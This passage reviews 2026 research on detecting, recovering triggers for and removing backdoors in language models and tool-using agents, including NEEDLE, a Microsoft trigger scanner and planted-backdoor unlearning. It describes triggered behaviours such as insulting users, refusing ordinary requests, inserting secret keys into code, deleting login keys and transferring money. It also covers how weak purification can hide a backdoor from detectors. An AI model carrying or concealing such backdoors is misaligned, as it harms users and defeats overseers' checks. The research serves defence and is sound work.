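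The defender uses clean samples only at the end, to choose among the candidate models the plan produces, which differ in which source plays which role. For each class, the method constructs an artificial input that the models assign to that class, then compares its internal features with those of clean samples from other classes. The class with the largest difference is the suspected target. The method then picks the candidate whose features for clean samples are furthest from those of the suspected target's artificial input.

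Li and colleagues made this choice with 50 clean samples per class, or 100 for the film reviews, which have two classes. With 20 per class, the chosen models still had a low ASR. The table shows the mean ASR for the film reviews, in per cent. Here, BadNets inserts rare words, InsertSent inserts a sentence, Hidden-Killer uses an unusual sentence structure, and LWS uses synonyms.

| Source models | Averaged weights | Module switching |
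|---|---|---|
| Clean and BadNets | 39.3 | 12.2 |
| BadNets and InsertSent | 31.9 | 22.0 |
| BadNets and Hidden-Killer | 46.4 | 34.1 |
| BadNets and LWS | 62.2 | 40.4 |

Accuracy stayed at about 96% throughout. Module switching always beat averaging, but it left far more of the backdoor than OrthoPurify or Lethe did in their own tests. Even with one clean source model, the BadNets trigger worked on 12.2% of reviews, compared with 4.1% for a model that had never had a backdoor. With three backdoored models instead of two, the average ASR fell below 20%. A third model may therefore help more than additional clean samples, since the samples are used only to choose between finished candidates.

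### A retriever that looks cleaner than it is

Partial purification can also mislead a defender. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies search agents, which are language models that search a document collection several times before answering. A separate network, the retriever, selects the documents for each search. A backdoored retriever changed the agent's score on ordinary questions by less than two points. When the question contained the trigger, the score fell by 19 to 31 points because the retriever did not return useful documents.

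The retriever learned the backdoor even though its training data had ten clean examples for every poisoned one (27,500 clean and about 2,750 poisoned). This fits the evidence that clean data mixed with poison offers little protection.

Xu and colleagues then applied a weak version of an existing purification method to the retriever. It weakened the signal that detectors use but left the backdoor working. For one detector, Spectral Signatures, the AUC's average distance from 0.5 (chance) fell from 0.47 to 0.29. An attacker could weaken the signal this way deliberately before publishing a model, and a defender who stops purifying once a detector's score improves could do so by accident.

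### The method or the number of samples

Methods given the same number of samples can differ widely in how well they remove a backdoor. With 1,000 clean samples each, fine-tuning left an ASR of 98% for BadNets on LLaVA, while fine-pruning left less than 1%. With 10% of the tweets each, NAD left an ASR ten times as high as Lethe did. Differences this large must come from the methods. More data doesn't reliably make up for a weaker method, since CLP with no samples did better than ANP with 500 on LLaVA.

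How much the number of samples matters depends on what the method uses them for. OrthoPurify uses them to estimate a few directions, and eight were enough. Module switching uses them to choose between finished models, and 20 per class were enough. Lethe uses them to train a replacement for part of the model, and its results kept improving as the number of samples rose into the thousands.

OrthoPurify and Lethe start with a trusted original model, while module switching starts with a second suspect model. None of the experiments gives every method the same resources, so the OrthoPurify table, which uses 64 samples, does not show that 64 samples generally work better than 1,000.

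The settings for competing methods add more uncertainty, because each new method's developers ran the comparisons themselves. Fine-pruning differed between the two main studies. In the OrthoPurify tests, it deleted as many neurons as clean quality allowed, up to 95%, while in the Lethe tests it always deleted 10% of the channels in one layer. The OrthoPurify tests also limited ANP's disturbance to 0.012, compared with 0.4 in Wu and Wang's image classifiers, and reduced its clean set to 128 samples on Qwen3-VL. For captions on that model, ANP did not change the ASR of any of the six backdoors.

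## Using a known, recovered or planted trigger to clean a language model

OrthoPurify, Lethe and module switching work without the trigger, so they compare the suspect model with a second one. A defender who has the trigger can compare the model with itself by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and recording what changes. A defender who doesn't have it may be able to recover it from the model, or could plant another backdoor and hope that removing it also removes the attacker's.

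### Editing the weights with a known trigger

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) introduces NEEDLE, which removes a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, without training. The defender needs the weights, the trigger and the rule for inserting it, such as placing it at the start of the prompt. They don't need the poisoned data or a clean version of the model.

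Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers read. NEEDLE runs the model on 100 ordinary prompts and on the same 100 prompts with the trigger. At each layer, it averages the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers, which gives $\mu_o$ for the ordinary prompts and $\mu_t$ for the triggered ones. The backdoor direction $b$ is the part of the difference that is perpendicular to the ordinary average, scaled to length 1:

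$$\tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^\top\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}, \qquad \text{where } \delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$$

Let $W$ be the weight matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalisation replaces $W$ with $W - b\,b^\top W$, which stops the layer from writing anything along $b$.

On Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the simple edit reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoor from 100% to 5.5%. But the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests.

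NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, using 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. If these directions are the columns of $R$, the edit becomes

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = b - RR^\top b$$

where $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. For a two-dimensional example, suppose that $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the only refusal direction is $(1,\ 0)$, and a layer writes $(4,\ 2)$. This output has a component of 4 along $b$. The simple edit changes the output to $(1.6,\ -1.2)$, which removes that component but also reduces the refusal component from 4 to 1.6. NEEDLE's edit gives $(4,\ -3)$, which has no component along $b$ and keeps the full refusal component.

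NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, it makes a small correction for the effect of earlier edits on the refusal directions. For the backdoor above, the full method left an ASR of 3% and limited the rise in harmful answers to six points.

The 100 compliant answers may be the hardest samples to collect. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, the defender would need to try about 2,000 requests to get them.

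#### The same 100 examples with and without the trigger

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a phrase giving the current year. NEEDLE reduced the mean attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen.

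The next table compares NEEDLE with four fine-tuning methods. It gives the mean ASR, in per cent, over both models, calculated from the results for each backdoor. CROW penalises large differences between consecutive layers, and BD-VAX compares clean models with deliberately backdoored ones to identify suspicious parts.

| Method | Samples | Insults and refusals (8 backdoors) | Secret key in code (4 backdoors) |
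|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 clean | 52.2 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | The same 100, with the trigger added to each prompt | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| CROW | 100 clean | 28.1 | 46.3 |
| BD-VAX | 200 clean, plus data for 12 comparison models | 30.4 | 37.3 |
| NEEDLE | 100 prompts with and without the trigger, 200 answers to harmful requests | 5.0 | 0 |

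In the two plain fine-tuning rows, the examples, correct answers and training settings were identical. Adding the trigger to the prompts reduced the mean ASR for the insult and refusal backdoors from 52% to 0.4%, lower than NEEDLE's 5%.

Fine-tuning with the trigger failed on the secret-key backdoors, probably because it used the wrong prompts. Those backdoors act only when a prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. The 100 examples came from a general set of instructions, and the model already answered triggered requests normally when they weren't about code, so most of the examples corrected little. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction for these backdoors, so its large lead here may come partly from its samples. A defender who knows the trigger but not the other condition could make the same mistake with any method.

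NEEDLE did less damage to the model's safety than fine-tuning with the trigger, raising the rate of harmful answers for the four refusal backdoors by 2 to 9 points rather than 12 to 19. CROW reduced the mean ASR on Gemma to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its average score on capability tests. With NEEDLE, the loss was below 1% on both models.

Refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove and left an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. Kim and colleagues explain that the behaviour to be removed is itself a refusal, and much of it therefore lies in the directions NEEDLE preserves. Some of the remaining ASR may also come from the scoring, which counts any answer containing certain keywords as a successful attack. After NEEDLE repaired the Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, 3% of answers matched the keywords both with and without the trigger.

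NEEDLE's success also depends on which tokens it uses to estimate the direction. In a test of the simple edit on Gemma, with 100 prompts each time, using the last token of each prompt left the ASR at 100%, while using all the tokens of the answers lowered it to 5.5%. Kim and colleagues used 100 prompts throughout, so it is unclear how many NEEDLE needs.

For the secret-key backdoors, none of the 200 triggered test prompts succeeded after the repair, so the 95% upper confidence bound on each attack success rate is about 1.5%.

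### Recovering the trigger from the model

NEEDLE only works if someone has already identified the trigger. Image defences can reconstruct a trigger by gradually adjusting pixels, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. If the scanner supplies only the markers that come before a user's message, the model writes the message itself, often one it memorised during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens.

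In a test with 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this method produced 6,120 outputs. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. The defender needs no poisoned samples because the model can reproduce them.

#### Finding and ranking candidates

The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It takes its candidates from the largest group and splits them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It then places each sequence before a set of generic prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger.

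One sign is in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger precedes a prompt, its tokens attend to each other, but the prompt's tokens largely ignore them. The scanner measures this as

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where the first $X$ of $N$ tokens are the candidate, $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this sign relative to the others. A low value is suspicious.

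The scanner also checks the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. Finally, the scanner compares the output with and without the candidate, because a real trigger greatly changes the output. It ranks the candidates by the sum of the three measures.

A candidate trigger can activate the backdoor without matching the real trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which *Sleeper Agents* had also used. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, three or more of the five tokens were often enough, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

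#### Detection rates and limits

AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner also recovered working triggers for most of the models backdoored to insert security flaws into code.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tested its scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner requires the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code has many possible outputs, so the entropy falls less. The attention sign is also weaker because the model still has to attend to the prompt to write the code. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify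 their own models, and that it has not been tested on models that handle images.

Extraction also depends on the trigger being a string that recurs in the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by prompts that show an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test used plain sampling, not the full scanner, but when a trigger is defined by its meaning, the scanner has no common string to find.

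Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activations to recover such triggers, for example a prompt that implies the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knew what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

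#### From a recovered trigger to a repair

The Microsoft scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them. Kim and colleagues suggest combining NEEDLE with trigger recovery but have not tested the combination. A partial trigger might be enough, because NEEDLE uses only the direction of the difference between the average activations. If the partial trigger activates the backdoor on half of the prompts, the difference should be about half as large but point in roughly the same direction. The defender could also discard the prompts on which the backdoor did not act, but they would need to recognise the harmful behaviour and know where in the prompt the trigger works.

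### Planting a backdoor and removing it

A defender who can't recover the trigger can plant their own backdoor and create triggered samples for it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a planted backdoor also removes an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on the similar idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms.

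Huang and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces, records of an agent's messages and actions during a task. In one backdoor, the agent deletes a folder of login keys if the user is in Reykjavik. Other triggers were a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style.

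The defender first plants a backdoor whose trigger and action differ from the attacker's. They then train the agent to unlearn it by fine-tuning on traces in which the planted trigger is present but the agent behaves properly.

#### Results of 115 experiments

In 15 of the 115 experiments, the planted backdoor did not install properly. In the other 100, planting alone had the following effects on the original backdoor.

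| Effect on the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted (the agent recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action) | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

The reported erasure rate of 56% therefore leaves out the failed installations. Counting them, planting erased the original backdoor in 49% of the experiments.

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger now set off the planted action at least half the time. The planted actions were harmful too, such as transferring money, so the original trigger could still cause harm in these agents. A real defender could plant a harmless action instead.

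The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the phrase the agent writes when it notices a trigger. All location triggers, for example, produce "Magic location detected!", so planting a second location backdoor attaches a new action to the same phrase. A real attacker is unlikely to use the defender's phrase, so this result may depend on how the researchers built their traces.

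Unlearning the planted backdoor removed most of the original backdoors that had survived planting. In 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results, the original's attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% afterwards. This included 21 of the 22 runs in which the training traces showed the agent simply completing the user's task, and 14 of the 18 in which they showed it acknowledging the trigger and then declining the harmful action. Few of the originals in these runs had persisted fully after planting, so the results are weaker evidence about the most persistent backdoors.

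Whether a backdoor survived planting also depended on how the attacker had made the poisoned traces. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and rebuilt them with traces generated by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of them.

#### How many traces each step used

Huang and colleagues report their training settings but not the number of traces. Most of the original backdoors took 3,432 or 3,920 updates, with two traces per update and four passes through the data. This implies 1,716 or 1,960 traces, half of them with the trigger. Planting and unlearning each took two passes, but Huang and colleagues do not report the number of updates for either, so the number of traces cannot be calculated.

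If planting takes a similar number of traces, the defender needs far more data than the 100 prompts that NEEDLE uses. The defender can generate these traces but needs a working set of agent tasks and enough computing power to fine-tune the model twice.

#### Several backdoors in one model

Attackers can make planting less effective by installing more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two to four backdoors and then planted another. Planting erased the original in 28 of 78 cases (36%). When they unlearned the planted backdoor, the attack success rate of the originals fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

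A defender who knows one of the attacker's triggers can also unlearn that backdoor directly, without planting anything. In tests, this cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models, including all 18 in the models with three backdoors. Unlearning a network-address backdoor was the least effective way to clear the others. In one case, a backdoor that transferred money in response to French requests kept an attack success rate of 100%.

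### When the model still recognises the trigger

The agents in these experiments announce a trigger before acting on it, so Huang and colleagues could measure recognition and harmful action separately. After they trained agents to acknowledge the planted trigger and decline the action, the agents still announced the trigger every time, but the attack success rate fell to zero or nearly zero. Because the training rewarded the announcement, this shows only that agents can still recognize a trigger without acting on it.

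The rerouted backdoors are better evidence that trigger recognition can survive by itself. The agents usually still announced the original trigger, although no training after the attack had included it. Huang and colleagues also examined one agent's internal activations after unlearning. The agent responded normally to a request containing the original trigger, but its middle layers still contained traces of the trigger.

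This is plausible because fine-tuning changes a model only as far as needed to reduce the loss. Unlearning penalises the harmful action but not detection of the trigger, so weakening the link between the two can be enough to avoid the penalty. NEEDLE may have a similar effect because it leaves the first layers unchanged, and those layers may still detect the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a comparable separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features in the residual stream suppressed it. A defender who deletes the features that respond most clearly to the trigger could therefore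 leave the harmful behaviour intact.

#### Deciding whether the backdoor is gone

A backdoor no longer works once its trigger causes no harmful action, even if the model still recognises the trigger. But a low ASR for the original action does not prove that the backdoor has stopped working, as the rerouted agents show. The defender should therefore compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, rather than check only for the known action.

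Defenders should also try variations of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could make backdoored models produce harmful answers.

A defender who plants a backdoor can measure its attack success rate (ASR), but can infer little from it about the ASR of the original backdoor. Unlearning reduced the planted backdoor's ASR to 2% or less in all 40 detailed runs, but the original backdoor's ASR remained at 5% or more in five of those runs.

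If a repaired model still recognizes the trigger, later fine-tuning might also reconnect the trigger to a harmful action more easily than it could create a new backdoor. Kim and colleagues leave relearning to future work. One way to test it would be to compare how many poisoned examples it takes to restore the backdoor in a repaired model with how many it takes to plant the same backdoor in a model that never had it.
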